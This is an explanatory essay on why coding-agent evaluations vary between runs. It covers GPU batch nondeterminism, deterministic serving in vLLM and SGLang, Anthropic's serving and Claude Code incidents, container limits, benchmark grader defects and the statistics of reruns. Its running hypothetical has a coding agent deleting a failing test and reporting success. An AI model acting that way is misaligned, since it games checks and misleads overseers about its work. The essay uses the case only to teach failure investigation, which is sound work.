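He showed the effect with one matrix multiplication. The program computed the first row of the result alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two versions differed by as much as 1,669. The difference is exaggerated because the calculation adds products as large as a million that mostly cancel out. Repeating either calculation gave the same result each time. Chips other than GPUs have the same problem.

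This explains how engineers can call a server deterministic while its users call it nondeterministic. The other requests are an input that the users cannot see. The missing property is batch invariance, which Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, define with a formula that, slightly simplified, reads

$$F(x, s; B) = F(x, s; B') \quad \text{for all } B, B'$$

where $F$ is the output, $x$ the prompt, $s$ the seed, and $B$ and $B'$ are any two states of the batch, on a fixed model and set-up.

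To keep outputs from changing with server load, Horace He had to change the three operations in a forward pass that add up many numbers: RMSNorm, which rescales a list of numbers using the average of their squares; matrix multiplication; and attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. For RMSNorm and matrix multiplication, the simplest fix is to use one method at every batch size, which made matrix multiplication about 20% slower. Attention is harder because the work for a long text in a small batch has to be split across cores. Standard software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 because four cores are free. Horace He's version fixes the size of the parts instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232, whatever the load.

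### Eighty accounts of one physicist

He then asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, for 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the three operations fixed, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

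This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the variation disappeared completely when He removed one suspected cause. If the timing of the cores had contributed, some differences should have remained.

The fix slowed the model down, though. In a test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a better attention step. The lab had put little work into optimising the deterministic version.

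### From a rounding error to a different answer

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these small differences can change results. They ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 configurations that varied the GPU type (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). They also compared number formats. BF16, a common choice for running models, keeps two to three decimal digits, while FP32 keeps about seven, so the three-digit example above is fairly realistic for BF16.

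The largest effect was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, its accuracy across the 12 configurations had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16. The length of its answer to a typical problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Both standard deviations were zero in FP32.

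Nine points on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the benchmark has only 30. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16. Yet more than 90% of its answers to those problems diverged at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of the changes in BF16 must have left correctness unchanged or cancelled each other out in the score.

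Running the model in FP32 would fix the problem, but it doubles the memory and the running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to FP32 only when the computation needs it, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

In one case, two answers to the same prompt split at a token where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration. Under another, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Rounding had moved each probability by about three points, which was enough to reverse their order. A shift of that size could not have put the third candidate, "need", first, because its probability was about 3% both times.

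After a split like this, rounding hardly matters. The model computes each new score from all the text so far, so later scores differ mainly because the texts differ. In the pair of Django runs described earlier, one agent wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other wrote "Let me check the Django source code". Those phrases mean almost the same, but the searches that followed returned different results, so from then on the two agents were working from different information.

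Longer runs have more chances to diverge. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a run of 50,000 tokens would have a 99.3% chance of at least one change. Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of runs by one coding agent first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0, and token 56 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it, and the agents' scores still varied between runs.

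### Deterministic serving in 2026

Operators can now get repeatable outputs if they run the model themselves. The open-source programs vLLM and SGLang both offer a deterministic mode, which is off by default. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, says the feature is still in beta, lists the models it has been tested on, and warns about its effect on speed. SGLang's documentation adds that a fixed seed makes runs repeatable even at temperatures above 0.

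Measurements of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a small model on one GPU, and recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. With it on, a prompt that had produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials produced only one. Xin and colleagues tested larger models spread over four GPUs, where the time per token rose to between 1.6 and 6.3 times the normal figure in SGLang and between 2.8 and 10.3 times in vLLM. According to *CoRun* (2026), the slower operations can cut the tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. The slowdown also affects other users. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed determinism forced its whole batch onto the slower operations and cut the server's output by 56%.

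Deterministic inference is slower than standard inference, but the gap is shrinking. The system that Xin and colleagues built takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software. They also found that, without a deterministic mode, changing only the load on a standard SGLang server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

Existing deterministic modes don't always make outputs exactly repeatable. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared scores bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server divided up a long prompt, and its reuse of stored results. On Llama 3.1-8B, the scores matched in every comparison with vLLM's mode, and with SGLang's when it used one of its two attention methods. On Gemma 3-4B, every deterministic configuration of both programs produced mismatches in all categories. However, vLLM's list of tested models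 includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, and a mismatch in the last bit of a score usually leaves the text unchanged. Evaluators who use a deterministic mode should still check that it works for their model.

vLLM's own developers ran into this. One of their automated tests generates text from the same prompt twice at temperature 0, once with a speed-up that makes the model process four tokens at a time instead of one, and requires identical outputs. It failed intermittently. The developer monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, traced the failures to batch invariance breaking down on one type of GPU. Rerunning until the test passed would have hidden a real fault in the feature under test.

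People who use a model through a company's servers have fewer options, because many of the strongest models no longer accept temperature 0. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* states that temperature must be 1.0 or unset for that earlier model. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message stating that GPT-5 nano supports only the default value of 1.

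Seeds are not a dependable substitute. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 but promised only its best effort to make outputs repeatable, and users in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that the company is phasing it out. Microsoft warns that responses on its Azure service may vary even when the seed and the system are unchanged. Cohere tells developers that consecutive requests with the same seed will return the same tokens, though a model update may change the output. So the common advice to rerun a failed task at temperature 0 is often impossible to follow, and even following it doesn't guarantee the same result.

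### "It was only rounding"

Suppose an engineer compares a failed run at temperature 0 with a successful one. The outputs match for 93 tokens and then diverge. The runs used different batch sizes, and the difference disappears in deterministic mode. The engineer concludes that rounding alone caused the difference and that the failure therefore means nothing.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, and few investigations of a failed run get that far. The second half doesn't follow. Rounding can reverse the order of two tokens only if their probabilities were already close, and they were close because of the model and the prompt. With perfect arithmetic, one token would still have been only slightly more probable, and a trivial change to the prompt might have reversed the order. With ordinary sampling at temperature 1, the agent would take each path about half the time. Rounding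 explains why this run took the path that led to failure, but not why the model gave that path about the same probability as the one that led to success.

How bad is that? A near tie between two tokens is not quite a near tie between success and failure. Suppose the agent would fail in a fraction $q_A$ of runs after one wording and $q_B$ after the other. If the wordings are equally probable, its failure rate from that point on is

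$$\frac{q_A + q_B}{2}$$

If the first wording always leads to failure and the second never does, the overall failure rate is 50%, and the engineer has found a serious problem. If they lead to failure 6% and 4% of the time, the overall rate is 5%, and the wording hardly matters. The failed run then probably went wrong at some later point, and the rounding error only made the two runs diverge. One pair of runs isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but the engineer could do so by restarting the agent from the point where the runs split, say 50 times with each wording, with sampling switched on.

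The later point may not involve a near tie. Perhaps rounding changes a harmless word, the agent goes on to write that the failing test looks outdated, and 3,000 tokens later the model gives deleting the test a probability of 90%. Given that text, the agent would normally delete the test. A rounding error led to the text in this run, but a user's choice of words could also lead to it.

A low failure count at temperature 0 is also little reassurance to the engineer. In He's experiment the birthplace came out as "New York City" only 8 times in 1,000, but rounding could produce both versions only if the two were close to a tie. Rounding errors depend on batch sizes, so they need not split a near tie evenly. A failure that appears 8 times in 1,000 under one pattern of traffic might appear far more often under another, or on a different GPU.

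If the server recorded the probabilities, the engineer can check whether rounding could plausibly explain the different outputs. Where the outputs first differ, the two tokens should have had nearly equal probabilities in both runs. If identical text gave "fix" 90% in one run and "delete" 90% in the other, the difference is far too large for rounding to explain, and the engineer should suspect a fault in the serving software.

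Dismissing a difference between outputs is sometimes fair. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, and nobody needs to investigate why a model gave one of them. The difference is unimportant because both answers are right, and the rounding would have been the same if one of them had been wrong.

### What an exact replay leaves out

With a deterministic system, the company could investigate the deleted test by replaying the run token for token, then changing one thing at a time to see what prevents the deletion. It would also have to hold the tools' results fixed, since even a new timestamp in a command's output changes the input.

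But rerunning a deterministic agent on the same task with the same seed adds no new evidence, so 20 passes out of 20 are no more informative than one. Suppose the agent deletes the test for 5% of seeds. With any one seed it either always deletes the test or never does, so a company that picks a single seed at random has a 95% chance of never seeing the deletion, however many times it reruns the task. Deterministic output can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong tokens.

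*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and opposes deterministic inference as an ideal, partly because one fixed output hides the range of outputs the model could give. That is a good objection to testing with a single seed, but an evaluator can get varied runs by changing the seed and still repeat any run by reusing its seed. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed to compute a random-looking number for each token, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total, which has the same effect as drawing from the probabilities. The company could run seeds 1 to 20, find that the agent deletes the test with seed 13, and replay that run as often as it likes.

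Setting the temperature to 0 to make an agent repeatable is risky because it may change how well the agent works. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a coding agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Another agent, built on Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0 and at its usual setting of 0.2. A company that tests an agent at 0 but releases it to customers at 1.0 may therefore misjudge how well it will work for them.

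Even with twenty seeds, the company has tested only one prompt. A customer might write "make the tests pass" where the evaluation used "fix the bug", and even an exact replay of the original runs won't show how the agent responds to the customer's wording.

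## Faults in servers, containers and graders that look like chance

Suppose the company's coding agent deletes a test in 5% of its runs. Every run might carry the same 5% risk. Or one run in twenty might land on an overloaded machine, where the agent always deletes the test, while on other machines it never does.

Uncertainty about the die is aleatory, which means it comes from chance in the process and remains even if everything about the circumstances of a run is known. The overloaded machine creates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing a condition, so anyone who knew which machine would handle the next run could predict the result.

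If a condition is present in a fraction $c$ of runs, and the agent fails in a fraction $q_1$ of the runs with it and $q_0$ of the runs without it, the overall failure rate is

$$p = c\,q_1 + (1-c)\,q_0$$

For the die, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both 0.05. For the machine, $c = 0.05$, $q_1 = 1$ and $q_0 = 0$. Both give $p = 0.05$, and if each run has an independent chance of landing on an overloaded machine, the two cases are equally likely to produce any given number of failures. Even after a million runs, the company could not tell them apart from the passes and failures alone. It would have to record the machine's load with each result.

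Real conditions often last for a while and then end. Suppose the machine was overloaded for one hour and the engineer's twenty reruns, made the next day, all pass. The engineer may take this as a sign that the failure was chance, but it points slightly the other way. If every run carried a 5% risk, twenty passes in a row would have a probability of only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If the overload caused the failure and is now over, twenty passes are certain. (A much smaller constant risk would also fit the reruns. It would make the original failure a coincidence, though not a surprising one for a company that runs thousands of tasks and looks into every failure.)

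Whether a failure counts as chance depends partly on how far the investigator traces its cause. Someone who knew the seed and every other input could in principle predict each sampled token. Evaluators still treat sampling as chance and an overloaded machine as a fault, because only the machine gives them something to repair.

### Three serving bugs in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Three separate bugs were responsible, and all three were active at the same time for about a week.

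The earliest was a routing error. On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests over servers and unintentionally sent more of them to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

The routing was also sticky, meaning that a server that had handled one request would probably handle the follow-ups too. Stickiness greatly changes how a fault looks to users. If every user sends 50 requests and the system misroutes 0.8% of them independently, about a third of users get at least one bad answer, usually among good ones. If the routing is perfectly sticky, 0.8% of users get only bad answers and the rest get none. Anthropic's system was somewhere between these extremes. About 30% of the people who used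 Claude Code, its coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted, and some fared much worse than others. A user who checked a bad answer by asking a follow-up question was likely to get another bad one, but a user who tried again in a new conversation might well have reached a correct server and blamed the first answer on chance.

On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The stray characters are much better evidence of a server fault than the syntax errors, because ordinary sampling would almost never produce them, whereas models make syntax errors anyway.

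The remaining bug affected the choice of tokens. Before drawing a token at random, Claude's software narrows the candidates to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99 or 0.999. To save time, the TPU servers found the top candidates with an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. But a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method return completely wrong results at certain batch sizes and with certain models, which could exclude even the most probable token.

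Suppose the coding agent's model gives "fix" a probability of 95.3% and "delete" 4.7%. If this fault drops "fix" from the list, "delete" is the only candidate left, and the agent is certain to delete the test. An engineer who knew about the usual 4.7% would see no reason to suspect anything but an unlucky draw, and a rerun with a different batch size would probably pass. Even a log of the model's probabilities would look normal if the software recorded them before narrowing the list.

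This compiler fault had existed for months. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed to be the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround, which had also been masking the compiler fault. The fault was a Heisenbug: whether it appeared depended on things that should have been irrelevant, such as which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 but never reproduced it on Sonnet 4. They removed the new code from Sonnet 4 anyway, which was sensible because they knew how the fault worked and that it was easy to miss.

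### Why the evaluations missed them

Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". This was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a syntax error may see the error message and correct it, so a grader that checks only the final result passes the run. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to users' conversations, especially unreported ones, which made it harder to find examples to reproduce.

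Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. To see how noise can hide a fault, suppose hypothetically that an agent fails 10% of tasks on a correct server and 30% on a wrong one. With 0.8% of runs on wrong servers, the formula above gives an overall failure rate of 10.16%. With 16%, the share at the peak, it gives 13.2%. The score would then have fallen by about three points, which is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between runs of an unchanged agent. An evaluation that doesn't go through the same routing as users' requests would not show even that drop. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

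Anthropic investigated because complaints grew in number and persisted in late August. According to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed user reports helped identify and isolate the bugs. But when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change, because the company had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes in its systems.

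InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected that the proposed remedies relied on evaluations when the code seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. This is a fair criticism of the response to the compiler fault. An evaluation of the whole agent can detect a missing token only through its effect on the score, and would need a great many runs to do so. A unit test can give the selection step a list of probabilities and check that the largest one is kept, at many batch sizes. It could still miss a fault that depends on the surrounding operations, but each trial would give a much clearer result.

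### Three product changes in March and April 2026

In the second incident, the servers that ran the models worked properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the coding agent to three changes in the software around the model:

| Start (2026) | Change | Runs it affected | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Those of users who kept the default | 7 April |
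| 26 March | A bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to write shorter messages | Those whose prompt included it | 20 April |

All three changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but only the last affected Opus 4.7, which came out on 16 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Together, the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic again had trouble telling them from the usual variation in feedback.

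The bug of 26 March was triggered when a user came back to a conversation after more than an hour, a condition that a rerun is likely to leave out. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Servers also store the text they have already processed, so that they don't have to process it again for the next request, but they delete it after a period without activity. Anthropic decided that the software should drop the old reasoning once after such a gap, since the servers would have to process everything again anyway. Because of the bug, the software dropped the reasoning again on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its current reasoning. It kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

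A user who opened a new session to check for the same mistake would have found that the agent worked well. A typical evaluation would have found the same, because it starts every task in a new session and lets the agent work without a long break. Reruns of this kind could not trigger the bug, however many there were. They would measure $q_0$ very precisely but provide no information about $q_1$.

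Anthropic's staff used Claude Code themselves, presumably with breaks, but two unrelated experiments kept them from seeing the problem. One was an internal test of how the server queued messages. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers used. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and it credits users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

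An investigator could not have found the other two changes by comparing a good run with a bad one if both were subject to them, as with the prompts in *ImpossibleBench*. The instruction about message length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers discovered its effect by removing lines of the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

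### Chips that return wrong results

A chip can also compute a wrong result without crashing or triggering an error check, which is called silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips. Most of these faults come from defects in the chip, and they can go unnoticed for long periods. In one case, a single wrong computation caused rows to go missing from a data-processing job's output.

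A permanent hardware defect can cause failures only some of the time. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent GPU faults with intermittent effects. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulates intermittent faults that can recur at a particular temperature, workload or power level. If one device in a thousand is defective, a server with eight devices has about a 0.8% chance of containing a defective one. A rerun will most likely go to a different server, and even on the same server the defective chip may behave correctly.

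Both papers are about training models, and neither establishes how often such errors spoil an agent's run, so an engineer shouldn't blame a bad chip without further evidence. Recording which machine served each run takes little work, and without that record nobody could notice that a rare failure always came from the same machine.

### Containers that run out of memory

Coding agents usually work inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and limits on memory and processor time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) investigates how those limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors.

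The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount and killed the container the moment it used more, so a brief jump in memory use could end an otherwise successful run. The leaderboard used the same specifications, but its provider let containers exceed their allocation for a while, so the same jump might not end a run there.

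Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six settings for resource limits, from strict enforcement to no limit, using the same model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% without limits. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to the loosest. That is a large difference on this benchmark, where the agents in fifth to thirteenth place were only about 5 points apart, according to *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*.

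Most of the runs that containers killed would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on its way to a correct solution. Between the strict setting and three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 points while the success rate stayed within the noise. Above three times, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, yet successes rose by almost 4. At least two points of that gain must therefore have come from runs that nobody would have recorded as infrastructure errors. With more memory, agents could install large packages or run heavy test suites, and so solve tasks in ways that the limits had ruled out. Counting logged crashes would therefore overstate the number of successes lost to crashes and miss some of the failures that the limits caused.

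The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs that needs less memory. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found that quintupling the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, though they didn't measure this formally. They suspect that the model's replies arrive more slowly when traffic is heavy. This is compatible with the company's 2025 statement that it never lowers a model's quality because of load or the time of day, since slower replies can be just as good, but an agent with a time limit will get fewer of them. Anthropic recommends running an evaluation at several times and on several days to average out the effect. Someone investigating a single failure would do better to record when each run happened and check whether the failures cluster at particular times.

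### What repairing Terminal-Bench revealed

Containers were not the only problem. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the same 89 tasks using user reports, records of earlier runs, AI reviewers and human maintainers, and found defects in 28. People and language models had already reviewed the tasks before release. In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions and the grader disagreed. In 43%, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the environment was at fault, often because memory, disk space or time was too tight. (Some tasks had more than one defect.)

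Some grader faults make an agent fail every time, but a grader with a hidden requirement can also make an agent pass some runs and fail others. In one task, the agent had to speed up a database query, and the grader required the database file to remain identical to the last byte, which the instructions didn't mention. Suppose an agent works on a copy of the database in some runs and on the original in others, and working on the original changes a few bytes. The agent would pass when it used the copy and fail when it used the original, although both solutions were valid under the instructions. The agent's choice between the two methods might be random, but the grader's hidden requirement would cause the failures.

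Success rates on five of the repaired tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, mainly because the graders began to accept valid solutions. Before the repair, an agent would have looked mostly incapable and occasionally lucky on those tasks. Some other repairs made tasks harder by preventing false passes. Across 19 agents, scores changed by up to 12 points, but the ranking stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old order and the new. A defective benchmark can therefore be good enough for ranking agents but useless for explaining why one of them failed a particular task.

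Changes in outside software produce a different pattern, in which an agent passes in March and fails in June or the other way round. A direct check is to run the task's reference solution, a known correct answer. If it used to pass and now fails, the agent is almost certainly not to blame for failing too. This check is more dependable than asking AI reviewers, because the cheaper models that Buchanan and colleagues tried often disagreed about which tasks outside changes had affected. Measured against the final set of repairs, the full audit procedure flagged tasks with 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall, which corresponds to finding 20 of the 28 repaired tasks and wrongly flagging 15 others. The audit had helped to choose the repairs, so these figures may overstate its accuracy.

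Time limits also had a large effect. In the repaired version, more than half of all failed runs ran out of time. The share was 68% with the Claude Code harness and 18% with Gemini CLI, Google's equivalent. With the model GPT-5.4, switching harnesses changed the score by about 20 points, but most of that gap disappeared when both harnesses had up to 32 times as long. If an agent normally needs nearly all the time allowed, a slightly slower network can turn a success into a failure, and the next run may finish in time.

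Terminal-Bench 4.0, from August 2026, addressed many of these problems. Following Anthropic's method, its developers first ran tasks with far more resources than they should need, then chose limits that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The developers fixed 19 tasks that users or their own test runs had shown to be flaky or badly specified, and removed eight, two of them because of quality or compatibility problems they couldn't resolve. Most remaining errors occur when the model refuses the task or exceeds its output limit. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page already lists a version 4.1.

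Users can now tell from the project's version number what to do with old results. If the developers change anything the agent works with, such as the instructions or the memory limit, the first number goes up and users have to run the agents again. If they change only the grader, the second number goes up and users can regrade their saved runs. If they change the documentation or repair an unreliable reference solution, the third number goes up and old results remain valid. An evaluator can apply the same reasoning to a single failure, because a saved run can be used to test the grader without running the agent again.

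### Checking the grader

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work, and tests it on 82 long engineering tasks. Each task has its own grader, a program that inspects the files the agent leaves behind. The researchers read the source code of all 82 graders. None uses a language model, connects to the network or draws a random number to reach its verdict. Two read the clock. One of these only sets file dates by a fixed amount, which cannot change the verdict. The other starts a service on the same machine and waits a limited time for it to respond, so a slow machine could in principle cause a failure.

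They then ran four strategies with two models on every task, three times each. In 490 of the 656 combinations, or 74.7%, all three runs had the same result. The graders are very unlikely to have caused the disagreement in the other quarter, since the code review indicates that the same final files should always get the same verdict, except perhaps in the one task with the service. The comparison between strategies also suggests that the graders weren't the cause. With GPT-5.4, agreement was 90.2% for a strategy that restarted the task after each failure and only 48.8% for one in which a separate safety monitor could block the agent's actions, although both used the same graders. The variation must have come from something else, such as the agent, the monitor or the tools, even though the researchers had set the temperature to 0.

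Reading the code can miss a faulty grader. When Buchanan and colleagues tried their audit on 34 tasks from a different collection, it missed a nondeterministic grader that human reviewers later found. Regrading a saved run, as in *MM-ToolSandBox*, is a more direct test. The company with the deleted test could run its grader 20 times on the files the agent left. If the verdict changes, the grader is at least part of the cause. If it never changes, the grader is probably consistent under those conditions, though it might still fail on a busier machine. A consistent grader can still be wrong, as the database task shows.

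Faults are harder to tell from chance when a model does the grading. In *ARIA*, the system for testing car touchscreens, a language model compares screenshots and decides whether the car's software behaved correctly. In five of the paper's six scenarios, repeated runs never reached conflicting verdicts and differed only because some stopped with an error. The paper concludes that this was true of all six, but in the sixth, which involved finding a Wi-Fi setting deep in the menus, one run correctly found that the feature worked, two falsely reported a bug, and two stopped with errors. Of all 30 runs, four stopped with errors and two gave wrong verdicts.

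The developers could look for the source of the two wrong verdicts by showing the grading model the saved screenshots several more times. If its verdicts vary, the grading is unstable. If it reports a bug every time, either the model consistently misreads the screen, or the agent reached a screen that made a working feature look broken. Counting errors and wrong verdicts together as "failures" would hide these differences.

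### When "infrastructure" is the lazy answer

An engineer who has learned how often servers and containers cause trouble may start to blame them for everything. "It was an infrastructure problem" can end an investigation just as early as "it was stochastic", and with as little evidence. The infrastructure explanation is also tempting because it means the agent wasn't at fault.

In Anthropic's experiment with memory limits, runs whose containers were killed would often have failed anyway. To test whether the kill caused a failure, someone has to give the agent more memory and see whether it then completes the task. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are about the same, the condition made no difference.

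Sometimes the agent's own choices trigger an infrastructure fault. One Terminal-Bench task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing large data-science packages, and under tight memory limits the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics with Python's built-in tools and stay within the limit. An agent that switches between these approaches from run to run will fail intermittently with an out-of-memory error. Although the limit is part of the infrastructure, the failure also reflects the agent's inconsistent choice of approach, which a user with a small server would want to know about.

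Whether a weakness shows up as an error can also depend on how developers build the system. Most of ARIA's errors occurred because one of its component models kept naming buttons that weren't on the screen until it ran out of retries. In a separate test of 30 scenarios, the full system stopped with an error in 8 and wrongly reported a bug in 10. A simpler version with a single agent had no errors but wrongly reported a bug in 18. An evaluator who excluded errors as technical faults would drop some of the cases that were hardest for the agents.

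Some failures on Terminal-Bench 4.0 are harder to attribute, because either the configuration or the model could be at fault. Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded its time or output limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole benchmark, more than three times the 6.5 billion that Opus 5 used. The developers had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, and they think it might have helped. A rerun with the setting on would show how many of the failures came from leaving it off.

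The deleted test could have this kind of mixed cause. Suppose the company finds from its logs that the machine was overloaded during the bad run, that the test timed out, and that the agent never deletes a test on a machine with normal load. The company can then prevent the failure in its own evaluations by adding capacity. But the overload only slowed the test. The agent responded by deleting it and reporting success, and it may do the same on a customer's overloaded machine.

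## Estimating a failure rate from repeated runs

The company needs to know how often the agent deletes the test, whether the cause is an overloaded machine or an unlucky token. The obvious method is to run the task many more times and count the deletions. Simple arithmetic shows that a few clean reruns prove much less than people tend to assume.

### What a clean rerun proves

The usual model treats a run as a draw that fails with probability $p$, however the other runs turned out. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make this assumption for a fixed agent on a fixed task in a fixed set-up. The probability that $n$ runs all pass is then

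$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose an agent fails a task in 2% of its runs. An engineer sees one failure and reruns the task five times. All five reruns pass with probability $0.98^5$, or 90%. If the engineer does 20 reruns, they still all pass 67% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again, the engineer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} = 148.3$$

which means 149 reruns. Checking a repair takes just as many. If a developer changes the prompt to prevent the failure and the next 20 runs pass, the same thing would have happened two times out of three without the change.

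The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no run fails. If $p = 3/n$, the probability of $n$ clean runs is about 5%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small $p$, that of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. This gives the rule of three, which states that after $n$ clean runs, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. The limit is 1% after 300 clean runs and 15% after 20, close to the exact value of 14%. The approximation is poor for five runs, where it gives 60% and the exact limit is 45%, but even the exact limit doesn't rule out an agent that fails 40% of the time.

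The company had one failure in 20 runs, so its best estimate of the failure rate is 5%. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 25%.

That calculation counts the original failure, which is correct only if the company had decided on the 20 runs beforehand. Suppose it had instead run 500 different tasks once each and then looked into the ones that failed. If every task has a 2% failure rate, about ten will fail. If the company reruns each failed task 20 times and includes the original failure in the count, its estimates will average 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Estimates from the reruns alone will average the correct 2%.

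### How far clean reruns should change a belief

Developers usually want to know how likely it is that they still have a problem, and that depends partly on what they believed before the reruns. Suppose a developer considers two possibilities equally likely: the agent still fails at some rate $p$, or the cause has gone and the failure will never come back. By Bayes' rule, after $n$ clean reruns the probability that the problem is still there is

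$$\frac{(1-p)^n}{(1-p)^n + 1}$$

| Failure rate if the problem is still there | After 5 clean reruns | After 20 | After 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | about 1 in a million | practically 0 |
| 10% | 37% | 11% | practically 0 |
| 2% | 47% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 49% | 47% | 32% |

Five clean reruns nearly rule out a problem that would show up in half of all runs. If the problem would show up in only 2% of runs, five clean reruns lower a developer's confidence that it is real from 50% to 47%, and 20 lower it to 40%. A developer who started out 90% sure, perhaps because the trajectory contained a suspicious line of reasoning, should still be 86% sure after 20 clean reruns.

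Even these modest changes assume that the reruns recreate the conditions of the first run. Reruns in a new session could not trigger the Claude Code bug that dropped earlier reasoning, so they provide no evidence about it.

### When runs are not independent draws

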